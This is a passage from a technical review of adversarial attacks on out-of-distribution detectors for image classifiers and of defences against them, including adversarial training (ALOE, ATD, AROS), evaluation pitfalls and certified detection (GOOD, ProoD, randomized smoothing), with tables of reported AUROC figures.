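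Each image in these experiments started inside its own class's cluster, so the attack only had to keep the features there while it changed the pixels. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and the ResNet-18 has 512 features, so there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which small pixel changes do not move the features. An attacker who can make large changes can exploit many of them. These results don't measure how easily an OOD image can reach a cluster, because an OOD image starts outside and a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes restricts how far its features can move.

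### A threshold that made a detector look robust

One of Borji's detectors at first seemed to resist the adaptive attack. It fitted a separate covariance matrix to each class, whereas the standard version uses one for all classes, and it flagged 100% of the attacked images at every $\lambda$. But Borji had set its threshold on the same images he had used to fit the covariances, and the detector also rejected 77% of other clean images. With a threshold set on separate clean images, it rejected 4% of clean images and none of the attacked ones.

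For 512 perfectly Gaussian features, a covariance matrix fitted to 5,000 images of one class partly captures their random variation. The squared distances of those images average 512, while those of new images from the same class average about 571. A threshold that rejects 5% of the fitting images lies near 562, so it would reject well over half of the new ones. One covariance matrix shared by 50,000 images captures much less of this variation, and the same procedure would reject about 7% of new images. The error would be larger in a collapsed network, where features of training images sit closer to their means than features of new images do.

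Anyone who reports a detection rate under attack should also report the rejection rate on clean images that were not used to fit the detector. Reusing the fitting images distorts AUROC less because AUROC needs no threshold, but it still requires in-distribution test images that were not used for fitting.

### Which figures can be compared

The table collects the results for Mahalanobis-type scores. AUROC figures are in percent, before and after the attack where the study gives both.

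| Study | Network and known classes | Images attacked | Attack aimed at | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | in-distribution and OOD | multi-layer detector | up to 1/255 | AUROC 88.5 → 32.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | in-distribution and OOD | multi-layer detector | up to 1/255 | AUROC 70.9 → 17.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | DenseNet, traffic signs | in-distribution and OOD | multi-layer detector | up to 1/255 | AUROC 98.3 → 70.5 |
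| Fort | ViT-L/16, CIFAR-100 | OOD only | Mahalanobis score | up to 1/255, at 384×384 | AUROC 98.0 → 41.3 |
| Fort | ViT-L/16, CIFAR-100 | OOD only | relative Mahalanobis score | up to 1/255, at 384×384 | AUROC 97.1 → 71.8 |
| Lorenz and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | in-distribution only | classifier | up to 8/255 | AUROC 84.5, clean against attacked |
| Borji | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | in-distribution, until unrecognizable | label and Mahalanobis distance | length about 12 | flagged 100 → 0 |
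| Borji | small transformer, CIFAR-10 | in-distribution, until unrecognizable | label and Mahalanobis distance | length about 12 | flagged 43 → 0 |

Fort's two rows use the same network, images and procedure, so they can be compared directly, though the weakness of the attack limits the comparison. The rows from Chen and colleagues can also be compared with each other, allowing for their different starting points.

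Comparing the DenseNet with the transformer is much less reliable, although both rows have a budget of 1/255. Chen and colleagues attacked both sides of each pair at 32×32 with clipped steps, while Fort attacked one side at 384×384 without clipping. The difference between 32.5% and 41.3% could come from any of these choices or from the networks themselves.

The 84.5% in the row from Lorenz and colleagues can't be compared directly with the other AUROC figures. It measures how well the detector identifies attacked photographs of known classes, none of which had been optimized against the detector. Borji's rows can't be ranked against the AUROC rows because they give the share of images flagged at one threshold and come from images that needed large pixel changes.

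## Training detectors on attacked examples

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence against perturbed inputs, and since 2020 researchers have adapted it to OOD detection. It helps a lot at a perturbation budget of 1/255. But when a 2022 study attacked both in-distribution and OOD images at 8/255, every earlier defence it tested did worse than chance. AROS, a method from 2025, has a reported AUROC of about 80% at that budget, but one experiment in the AROS paper suggests that the attacks used to test it were too weak.

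### Why attacked familiar images are not enough

Experiments by Sehwag and colleagues suggested that adversarial training on in-distribution images makes a network less sensitive mainly near those images, so many attacks that start from OOD images still succeed.

A second problem is where to set the detector's threshold. Suppose a single number describes each image, and the attacker can change it by up to 1. In-distribution images lie between 0 and 9, OOD images start at 11.2, and the detector accepts everything below a threshold $k$. Then $k$ must be above 10 to accept every attacked in-distribution image, and at most 10.2 to reject every attacked OOD image.

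Training on attacked in-distribution images alone enforces only the first condition. The threshold $k$ could end up at 15, and the detector would then accept unaltered OOD images up to 15 and attacked ones up to 16. Adding unaltered OOD images to the training set pushes $k$ below 11.2, but at $k=11$ an attacker can still get OOD images between 11.2 and 12 accepted. Only training on attacked OOD images forces $k$ into the narrow range that works. The OOD training images also have to be close to the in-distribution ones. If the closest OOD training images are at 20, any threshold from 10 to 19 satisfies the training conditions.

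### ALOE: attacking both kinds of image

ALOE, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed alongside their attacks, imposes both conditions. It needs an auxiliary set of outliers, meaning images that belong to none of the known classes and are also different from the OOD images used for testing. For a classifier with probabilities $F_\theta(x)_c$, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\max_{\delta}\big[-\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\max_{\delta}\Big[-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_c\Big].$$

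The first term is ordinary adversarial training on in-distribution images with label $y$. The second is the cross-entropy between the network's output and a uniform distribution over the classes. With ten classes, the second term has a minimum of about 2.3, when the network gives each class a probability of 10%, and rises to about 6.1 when one class has 99% and the others share the remaining 1% equally. The inner maximization therefore searches for the change that makes the network most confident about an outlier, and the outer minimization trains the network to keep its probabilities close to uniform despite that change.

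Chen and colleagues set $\lambda=0.5$ and took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web image dataset, after removing those also in CIFAR. They compared ALOE with versions that leave out parts of the objective. The table gives results in percent for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD test sets, with the highest class probability as the score. The attack changed both in-distribution and OOD images by up to 1/255.

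| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, attacked | Classification accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 10.34 | 99.98 | 94.08 |
| Attacked in-distribution images only | 87.23 | 66.73 | 98.44 | 92.97 |
| Attacked in-distribution images, unaltered outliers | 97.76 | 78.39 | 88.91 | 93.35 |
| ALOE: both attacked | 98.34 | 91.26 | 53.99 | 93.89 |

Each added condition raised the AUROC under attack, in the order the threshold example predicts. ALOE lost only 0.19 points of classification accuracy. Its AUROC was 91.26%, but its FPR95 was still 53.99%. Scoring the same network with ODIN instead reduced the FPR95 to 41.59%.

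ALOE's results depended heavily on the task. On traffic signs, its AUROC under attack was 98.95% and its FPR95 was 0.66%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 61.20% and 92.01%. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell, from 75.26% to 71.62%.

Larger attack budgets were also harder to defend against. On CIFAR-10, ALOE's AUROC was 83.26% at 2/255, 73.46% at 3/255 and 75.52% at 4/255. The rise from 3/255 to 4/255 probably means that a separate network was trained for each budget, since a larger budget should never help the same network. The ordinary networks, whose training doesn't depend on the budget, scored lower with each increase.

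### The 2022 re-test at 8/255

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues objected in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (NeurIPS 2022) that earlier defences had been tested with either very small perturbation budgets or attacks aimed at something other than the detector. They trained the defences with a budget of 8/255 and used the same budget for an end-to-end PGD attack on each detector's own score. The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, averaged over eight OOD sets that range from handwritten digits to photographs of birds.

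| Detector | No attack | In-distribution images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial training, Mahalanobis | 77.1 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 23.2 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| ALOE, highest class probability | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
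| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

ATOM trains on attacked outliers but leaves the in-distribution images unaltered. OSAD adds denoising layers and a reconstruction task to adversarial training. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy on unaltered images. OpenMax is a score computed by recalibrating the classifier's outputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed ATD.

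When the attacker altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, every detector except ATD fell below 50%, and the same happened on CIFAR-100. When the attacker altered only one kind, several defences stayed above chance, including HAT and ALOE. The evaluation used 100 PGD steps against ATD and ATOM but only ten, from a single random start, against the other earlier methods, so a longer attack might have lowered those methods' scores further.

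ALOE's decline between 1/255 and 4/255 in the original study suggests that the larger budget accounts for much of its fall from 91.3% to 28.7%. The budget isn't the only cause, because the two studies used different OOD test sets and trained ALOE separately, and its AUROC was 14 points lower in the re-test even on unaltered images.

Fort concluded from attacks on a large transformer that the relative Mahalanobis score resists attack better than the plain one, but the re-test also suggests that this advantage isn't general. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared the two scores on six networks for each of the two CIFAR datasets. The plain score had the higher AUROC in eight of the twelve comparisons when they attacked only the OOD images, as Fort did, and in nine when they attacked both in-distribution and OOD images. However, most of these networks had some form of adversarial training, unlike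 Fort's, and using ten attack steps may favour one score over the other.

A detector's measured robustness can depend on which component the attack targets. OSAD's original tests used attacks on its classifier. In one experiment, its detection AUROC was 81.3% under attacks of that kind but 54.4% under an attack on the detector. The gap was smaller for ATD, which scored 91.8% and 83.7%.

### ATD: a discriminator on robust features

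ATD, short for adversarially trained discriminator, doesn't measure distances to class means. A small network $D$ reads the penultimate features and outputs the probability that they come from an in-distribution image. The features come from a network $f$ that has already been through HAT, so small pixel changes move them less than in an ordinary network. ATD trains $D$ together with a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into artificial feature vectors:

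$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\log\min_\delta D(f(x+\delta))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\log\big(1-\max_\delta D(f(x+\delta))\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big).$$

The discriminator learns to score in-distribution images high and outliers low, even when an attack has altered the images to push their scores the other way. It also learns to score generated features low, while the generator is trained to produce features that score high. The generator is needed because any fixed set of outliers covers only some of the inputs a detector might receive. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had it produce features instead of images because a few hundred numbers are easier to imitate than a whole image.

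The method does not attack the generated features, since the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. In a two-dimensional example, attacking the generated points gave no extra robustness, perhaps because those points change throughout training and leave the discriminator without a stable target. In the same example, robustness on in-distribution points conflicted with robustness on outliers, because attacking the in-distribution points during training widened the accepted region around them, while attacking the outliers tightened it.

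Most of the benefit seems to come from the robust features. The table gives AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10 for ATD with parts replaced or removed.

| Version | No attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Features from an ordinary network | 70.6 | 2.9 |
| HAT features, discriminator trained without attacks | 94.7 | 51.1 |
| No feature extractor, discriminator reads images | 92.3 | 56.0 |
| Full ATD | 94.3 | 69.3 |

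Adversarially training the discriminator achieved almost nothing with an ordinary feature extractor. A discriminator can't separate two groups of images if an attacker can move either group's features to where the other group's lie.

ATD passed one check for misleading gradients, because attacking it directly did more damage than transferring attacks from other detectors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed perturbations on seven other detectors and tested ATD on the altered images. With both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images attacked, ATD's AUROC was between 86.5% and 92.8%, compared with 69.3% under the direct attack.

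### AROS: stable points for features

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, ICLR 2025) presents AROS, a method that needs no outlier images. AROS starts with a classifier adversarially trained on in-distribution images alone and removes its final layer. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, draws random points from it, and keeps only those with very low density as artificial outliers. By default, these are points less likely than about 99.9% of the training features. They lie just outside the class clusters, where outliers are most useful according to the threshold example.

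AROS then passes a feature vector through a layer that lets it move for a fixed time according to a differential equation,

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=g(z),\qquad z(0)=f(x),$$

and reads off its position at time $T=5$. The function $g$ is a small trained network. A point $z^*$ with $g(z^*)=0$ is an equilibrium, because a vector that starts there doesn't move. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if vectors that start nearby stay close and eventually return to it. This holds if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of $g$ at $z^*$ has a negative real part.

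For example, let $z$ be a single number that follows $dz/dt = g(z) = z - z^3$. This equation has stable equilibria at $-1$ and 1 and an unstable one at 0. Suppose OOD inputs settle at $-1$ and in-distribution inputs at 1. If an attacker moves an OOD input from $-1$ to $-0.2$, it returns to within 0.001 of $-1$ by time 5. But if the attacker can push it to 0.1, it reaches 0.998 in the same time. Stability therefore protects against perturbations that don't cross the boundary at 0, but it moves any input that does cross toward the in-distribution equilibrium.

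The training loss has four terms. The first trains the detector to tell in-distribution features from the artificial outliers. The second keeps $g$ small at those features, so that they lie near equilibria. The third pushes the diagonal entries of the Jacobian to be strongly negative, and the fourth makes each diagonal entry larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Each eigenvalue of a matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If every diagonal entry is $-3$ and the other entries in each row add up to 1 in absolute value, all the eigenvalues have real parts between $-4$ and $-2$. The published formula has the wrong sign on the third term and would reward positive diagonal entries, so anyone using the method should check the released code.

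The final layer has two outputs, one for in-distribution inputs and one for OOD inputs. Its two weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the layer can't amplify a perturbation. Mirzaei and Mathis add it to keep the two groups of equilibria far apart. The detector's score is the probability of the OOD output.

The theory does not certify robustness. The definition of stability guarantees that vectors return to each equilibrium from some neighbourhood around it, but does not specify how large that neighbourhood is. It also concerns changes to the features, whereas the attacker changes pixels. How far a pixel change can move the features depends on the extractor, which was trained on attacked in-distribution images only and so was never trained to limit changes in the features of OOD images.

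### Results for AROS

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the detector's score end to end, on both in-distribution and OOD images. They used PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, AutoAttack (a standard collection of attacks, including one that uses no gradients) and an adaptive version of AutoAttack that adjusts its starting directions to the defence. They reran earlier methods under the same attacks, including RODEO, which generates outlier images with large pretrained models. The table gives AUROC in percent at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

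| Known data and OOD data | Detector | No attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 78.8 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ATD | 82.0 | 37.1 | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | RODEO | 75.6 | 37.8 | 35.9 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | AROS | 88.2 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ATD | 57.5 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
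| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | RODEO | 61.5 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | AROS | 74.3 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 65.2 |

Over ten repeated runs, the 80.1% had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, AROS had an AUROC between 68.1% and 75.3% on five OOD sets, and no other method exceeded 22%. The results were weaker on FPR95, which rose from 39.3% to 45.2% under attack when CIFAR-100 was the OOD set for a CIFAR-10 detector.

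ATD's 37.1% is much lower than the 69.3% in its own paper, mainly because this test is harder. CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images far more than handwritten digits do, and digits were one of the eight OOD sets in ATD's paper. AROS's advantage was also smaller on some easier tasks. With LSUN scene photographs as the OOD set for CIFAR-10, RODEO scored slightly higher than AROS under PGD (85.1% against 82.4%).

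Some of the comparison figures look wrong. For ALOE, the results table lists the same figures on LSUN, and the same figures on iSUN, another set of scenes, whether the known data is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The same is true for ATD. Networks trained on different data would almost never agree to the first decimal place on all of these figures. At least one set is probably a copying error, so the averages for the two methods are unreliable. The CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 results above are not affected.

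### Whether misleading gradients explain the result

Several of the standard checks favour AROS. Its AUROC fell as the attack budget grew, from 85.5% at 2/255 to 80.1% at 8/255 and 70.3% at 16/255. Three transferred attacks at 16/255 left its AUROC between 82.3% and 84.7%, so they did less damage than the direct attack, as expected. AutoAttack's gradient-free search found few successful inputs that PGD had missed.

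An ablation by Mirzaei and Mathis suggests the opposite. They replaced the adversarially trained extractor in AROS with an ordinary one and changed nothing else. The detector's AUROC was then 56.7% under PGD at 8/255, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. An attacker can move an ordinary network's features a long way within that budget. In the same study, PGD lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score for an ordinarily trained classifier from 88.5% to 4.3% on the same task, and ATD's AUROC with ordinary features fell to 2.9%. AROS uses only the features, so if the attacker can give OOD images in-distribution features and in-distribution images OOD features, its AUROC should also fall close to zero.

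A plausible explanation is that the differential-equation layer leaves the attack without useful gradients. In the one-dimensional example, by time 5 the equation shrinks both a small displacement from $-1$ and the gradient with respect to the starting point by a factor of $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, but rounding errors can corrupt the sign of a gradient this small. The gradient at an equilibrium also gives little information about what happens across the boundary, where the equation would carry the input to a different equilibrium.

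In the ablation, the attack probably failed on a detector that should have been easy to fool, so the 80.1% is best read as an upper limit on the AUROC under a stronger attack. This doesn't show that AROS is broken, because its robust extractor limits how far the features can move.

One direct test of AROS would compute the attack without its extra layer. The attacker would perturb images against the Mahalanobis score of the same extractor's features, moving OOD images towards a class mean and in-distribution images away from all class means, and then submit them to AROS. If the AUROC falls well below 80%, the extra layer was hiding successful attacks. The attacker could also match the features of a particular in-distribution image, as Liang and colleagues did.

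The contribution of the stability terms also depends on this test. When Mirzaei and Mathis kept the robust extractor and the artificial outliers but trained with the classification term alone, the AUROC under attack was 17.6%. The stability terms appear to add more than 60 points. Both detectors use the same features, so an attacker can move those features equally far against either one. The stability terms might have put the boundary in a much better place, or they might have made it harder for PGD to find.

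### The sharpness-aware defence

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes SaGD, a defence that still scores inputs by the geometry of their features. Its network projects the features into two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space. Distances in hyperbolic space grow quickly towards the edge, which suits data with a tree-like hierarchy. The training losses pull images of the same class together in both spaces. The detector then uses the nearest-neighbour score.

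SaGD trains on attacked in-distribution images and uses no outliers. Its attack, called Jitter, rescales the classifier's outputs and adds noise so that the search doesn't stall. Adversarial training tends to produce a loss that changes sharply with small changes in the network's weights, which makes training unstable. SaGD therefore uses an optimizer that searches for weights around which the loss stays low. Removing the Jitter training raised the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by about 46 points, while removing the optimizer raised it by only about 5.

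Under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, SaGD's reported AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.70%, compared with 95.77% without an attack and 79.63% for ATD under the same attack. These numbers are much higher than any others at this budget, probably because the attacks targeted the classifier instead of the nearest-neighbour score. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC rose from 87.26% to 88.13% under PGD, and four of the five attacks in the comparison raised it. An attacker who optimizes against the detector can always leave an image unchanged, so a well-run attack on the detector shouldn't make it more accurate.

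The undefended detectors in the same comparison also did suspiciously well. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 73.58% under PGD on CIFAR-10. In the 2022 re-test, ten end-to-end steps at the same budget on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images reduced the transformer's Mahalanobis AUROC to zero. The OSAD experiment shows how much results can differ between the two kinds of attack. SaGD may well be more robust than an undefended detector, but measuring by how much would require an end-to-end attack on its distance score.

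### What robustness costs

The table compares the methods tested against end-to-end attacks on their own scores. CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, and the attacks alter both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. AUROC is in percent.

| Budget | Detector | Study | OOD test images | AUROC, no attack → attacked | Extra images the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | ALOE | Chen and colleagues | average of six sets | 98.3 → 91.3 | outliers (80 Million Tiny Images) |
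| 8/255 | ALOE | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | average of eight sets | 84.3 → 28.7 | outliers |
| 8/255 | ATD | Azizmalayeri and colleagues | average of eight sets | 94.3 → 69.3 | outliers (Food-101), SVHN to choose the best discriminator |
| 8/255 | ATD | Mirzaei and Mathis | CIFAR-100 | 82.0 → 37.1 | as above |
| 8/255 | AROS | Mirzaei and Mathis | CIFAR-100 | 88.2 → 80.1 | none |

At 1/255, robustness barely reduced AUROC on unaltered images. ALOE had an AUROC of 98.34% without an attack, compared with 98.54% for the same network trained on unaltered outliers and in-distribution images. The reduction was larger at 8/255. Over the 15 pairs of datasets in Mirzaei and Mathis's main comparison, AROS averaged 82.0% without an attack and 74.0% under PGD. The best detector on unaltered images averaged 93.4%, but only 1.6% under attack.

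The choice of extractor affects the trade-off between AUROC on unaltered images and AUROC under attack. When AROS used a WideResNet adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, its AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images rose from 88.2% to 91.2%, but its AUROC under attack fell from 80.1% to 75.2%. With a similarly pretrained vision transformer, the figures were 94.3% and 71.6%. Adding photographs of food to the artificial outliers had less effect, raising AUROC from 88.2% to 90.4% without an attack and from 80.1% to 81.6% under attack.

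Training on attacked examples can also lower classification accuracy, though the detection papers report less about this. ALOE lost 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, both at a budget of 1/255. ATD and AROS take their features from classifiers adversarially trained at larger budgets, which usually reduces accuracy more. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, such training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.9% to 83.7%. An engineer could avoid the loss by using an ordinary network for the labels and a robust one only for detection, but the system would have to run both on every image, and an attacker could still change the label of any image the detector accepts.

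Robust training also takes more computation. On one workstation graphics card, AROS took about 30 hours to train for CIFAR-10, half of it spent training the adversarially trained classifier. For ImageNet it took about 430 hours, including 150 to produce the artificial outliers.

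## Smoothing, certificates and the limits on robust detection

The robustness of AROS remains in doubt because a better attack may exist than the ones its designers tried. A certificate removes that kind of doubt by proving an upper bound on the score that any perturbation within a given budget can produce for a given input. If the bound for an X-ray is below the detector's threshold, no attacker who stays within the budget can get that X-ray accepted.

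The highest score an attacker could reach lies between the best score found by a known attack and the certified bound. Scoring each OOD image by its certified bound gives the guaranteed AUROC, which is a lower limit on the true worst-case AUROC, and scoring it by the best attack gives the robust AUROC, which is an upper limit. A detector without a certificate has a guaranteed AUROC of 0%, because nothing rules out a perturbation that reaches the maximum score.

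### Interval bounds and GOOD

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, certified a detector that scores images by their highest class probability. Their method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), uses interval bound propagation, which sends a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Each pixel value starts with the range from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns the lower and upper ends of its inputs into those of its outputs:

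$$\overline z=\sigma(W_+\overline x+W_-\underline x+b),\qquad \underline z=\sigma(W_+\underline x+W_-\overline x+b).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, $W_+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W_-$ only the negative ones. A unit's value is largest when its positively weighted inputs are at the top of their ranges and its negatively weighted inputs are at the bottom.

Take an image with two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.4, and a budget of 0.1, so the values can range over $[0.4,0.6]$ and $[0.3,0.5]$. Suppose a layer computes

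$$z_1=\max(0,\ x_1-x_2),\qquad z_2=\max(0,\ x_1+x_2-0.5),$$

and the score is $z_1+z_2$. The unaltered image scores $0.1+0.4=0.5$. The upper end of $z_1$ is $0.6-0.3=0.3$ and the upper end of $z_2$ is $0.6+0.5-0.5=0.6$, so no perturbation can push the score above 0.9.

The true maximum is 0.7, because $z_1$ reaches 0.3 when $x_2=0.3$ and $z_2$ reaches 0.6 when $x_2=0.5$, and $x_2$ can't have both values. With a threshold of 1, the calculation proves that the detector will reject every perturbed version of this image. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector would still reject them all, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it. The gap between the bound and the true maximum grows from layer to layer, so interval bounds are most useful for shallow networks trained to keep the bounds small.

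To bound the confidence, Bitterwolf and colleagues bound the difference between every pair of logits. If $u_{kl}$ is the most by which logit $k$ can exceed logit $l$, the highest class probability is at most

$$\max_k\ \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{C}e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.2, the confidence can't rise above 12%.

GOOD trains on labelled in-distribution images and on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, and it lowers the bound itself on the outliers. Some of those outliers show CIFAR-10 classes even after filtering, and forcing low confidence on them also lowers confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. The GOOD80 version therefore applies the certified loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds, while GOOD100 applies it to all outliers.

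The table gives AUROC in percent. Only the OOD images change, and the budget is per pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Known data | Budget | OOD images | Version | No attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | clothing pictures | GOOD100 | 100.0 | 78.0 |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | handwritten letters | GOOD100 | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | GOOD100 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
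| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD80 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD100 | 70.0 | 54.2 |

The SVHN result is strong, since its budget of 0.03 is almost 8/255. For letters, the best attack reduced the AUROC only to 53.8%, so the true worst case is between 3.3% and 53.8%. The weakness is partly due to the task, because some letters look exactly like digits and a budget of 0.3 can probably turn others into digits. No detector should be able to certify an input that the attacker can turn into a real member of a known class.

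The CIFAR-10 rows show how much a guarantee can reduce clean performance. A detector that assigned random scores would keep its AUROC of 50% under any attack. GOOD100's guaranteed AUROC is only four points higher, and its clean AUROC is about 14 points lower than that of the same network with ordinary training.

### ProoD: a certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about five points below a standard ResNet-18, because interval bounds restricted it to a shallow architecture. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided the restriction by certifying a separate network. Their system, ProoD, has a small discriminator that outputs a probability $q(x)$ that the image is in-distribution, and an ordinary classifier with class probabilities $p_y(x)$.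 It combines them as

$$P_y(x)=q(x)\,p_y(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{C}.$$

When $q$ is near 0, every class gets about the same probability, whatever the classifier outputs. Since $p_y$ can't exceed 1, the combined confidence obeys

$$\max_{\delta}P_y(x+\delta)\le\frac1C+\frac{C-1}{C}\max_{\delta}q(x+\delta).$$

If interval bounds show that $q$ stays below 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence stays below 28%, even if the attacker completely controls the classifier. The proof doesn't involve the classifier, so the classifier can have any depth.

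Meinke and colleagues trained the five-layer discriminator on interval bounds with a budget of 0.01. They tried ten architectures with five to eight layers and found no link between size and the strength of the guarantee. They then trained the classifier to give low confidence to unaltered outliers, so ordinary OOD detection doesn't depend on the weak discriminator.

Before that step, they raise the discriminator's output by a constant $\Delta$, which multiplies the odds of "in-distribution" by $e^\Delta$. A larger $\Delta$ brings clean performance closer to that of the ordinary classifier but weakens the guarantee. In the table, $\Delta$ is 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet, which contains nine types of animal. AUROC is in percent.

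| Known data | OOD images | No attack | Guaranteed, 0.01 | Best attack, 0.01 | Guaranteed, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | classrooms | 100.0 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.5 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | flowers | 96.9 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 42.8 |
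| Restricted ImageNet | cars | 99.9 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 56.0 |

Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, the same as for ordinary training. At the smaller budget, the guaranteed AUROC is within 1.4 points of the AUROC under attack, so a stronger attack could lower the latter by at most that much. Empirical defences have no such guarantee. The guaranteed AUROCs are modest, and several are below the 50% expected from a random score. They are useful mainly in comparison with a similar classifier without the discriminator, whose AUROC under attack was below 3% on all of these OOD sets.

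A detector in use needs a threshold, and ProoD guarantees almost nothing at the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Its guaranteed FPR95 was between 99.9% and 100% for all three in-distribution datasets. An OOD image raises the guaranteed AUROC if the upper bound on its confidence is below the confidence of some in-distribution images, but it lowers the guaranteed FPR95 only if that bound is below the confidence of nearly all of them. The discriminator alone did better on Restricted ImageNet, with a guaranteed FPR95 of 64% to 68% on flowers, aircraft and cars, though it accepted more than half of those images even without an attack.

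ProoD also prevents the near-100% confidence that ReLU networks normally show far from the data. The discriminator's final weights are all negative, and the activations in its last hidden layer can't be negative. As an input moves outwards along a line, those activations usually grow, which drives $q$ to 0 and every class probability to $1/C$.

### The two defences that Meinke and colleagues broke

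The guarantees mattered partly because Meinke and colleagues found that two published defences, ATOM and ACET, were much weaker than reported. Both train on attacked outliers. The ATOM paper had reported nearly perfect AUROC under attack for its released ATOM and ACET networks, which were trained at 8/255.

With a budget of 0.01, about a third as large, the AUROC of the ATOM network for CIFAR-10 fell to between 8.6% and 40.0% on four OOD sets. For CIFAR-100, the ATOM network fell to 15.0% or less and the ACET network to 2.1% or less. The ACET network for CIFAR-10 kept an AUROC of 80.5% to 98.3%, so the attack broke three of the four networks.

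The earlier attacks had probably stalled because a network trained to give constant low confidence on outliers can have a gradient of exactly zero around them. Meinke and colleagues therefore started from several points within the budget, including a version of the image with reduced contrast and copies with tiny random noise. They ran two forms of PGD (one with 500 steps and five restarts) and a gradient-free search, and kept the highest confidence found for each image.

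### Averaging over random noise

Interval bounds need the details of every layer. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used randomized smoothing instead, which treats the network as a black box. It replaces a function $F$ with its average over noisy copies of the input,

$$G(x)=\mathbb E\,[F(x+\eta)],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

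Moving the input a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the two clouds mostly overlap. The average therefore can't change much. If $F$ lies between 0 and 1, the standard bound is

$$G(x+\delta)\le\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(G(x))+\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big),$$

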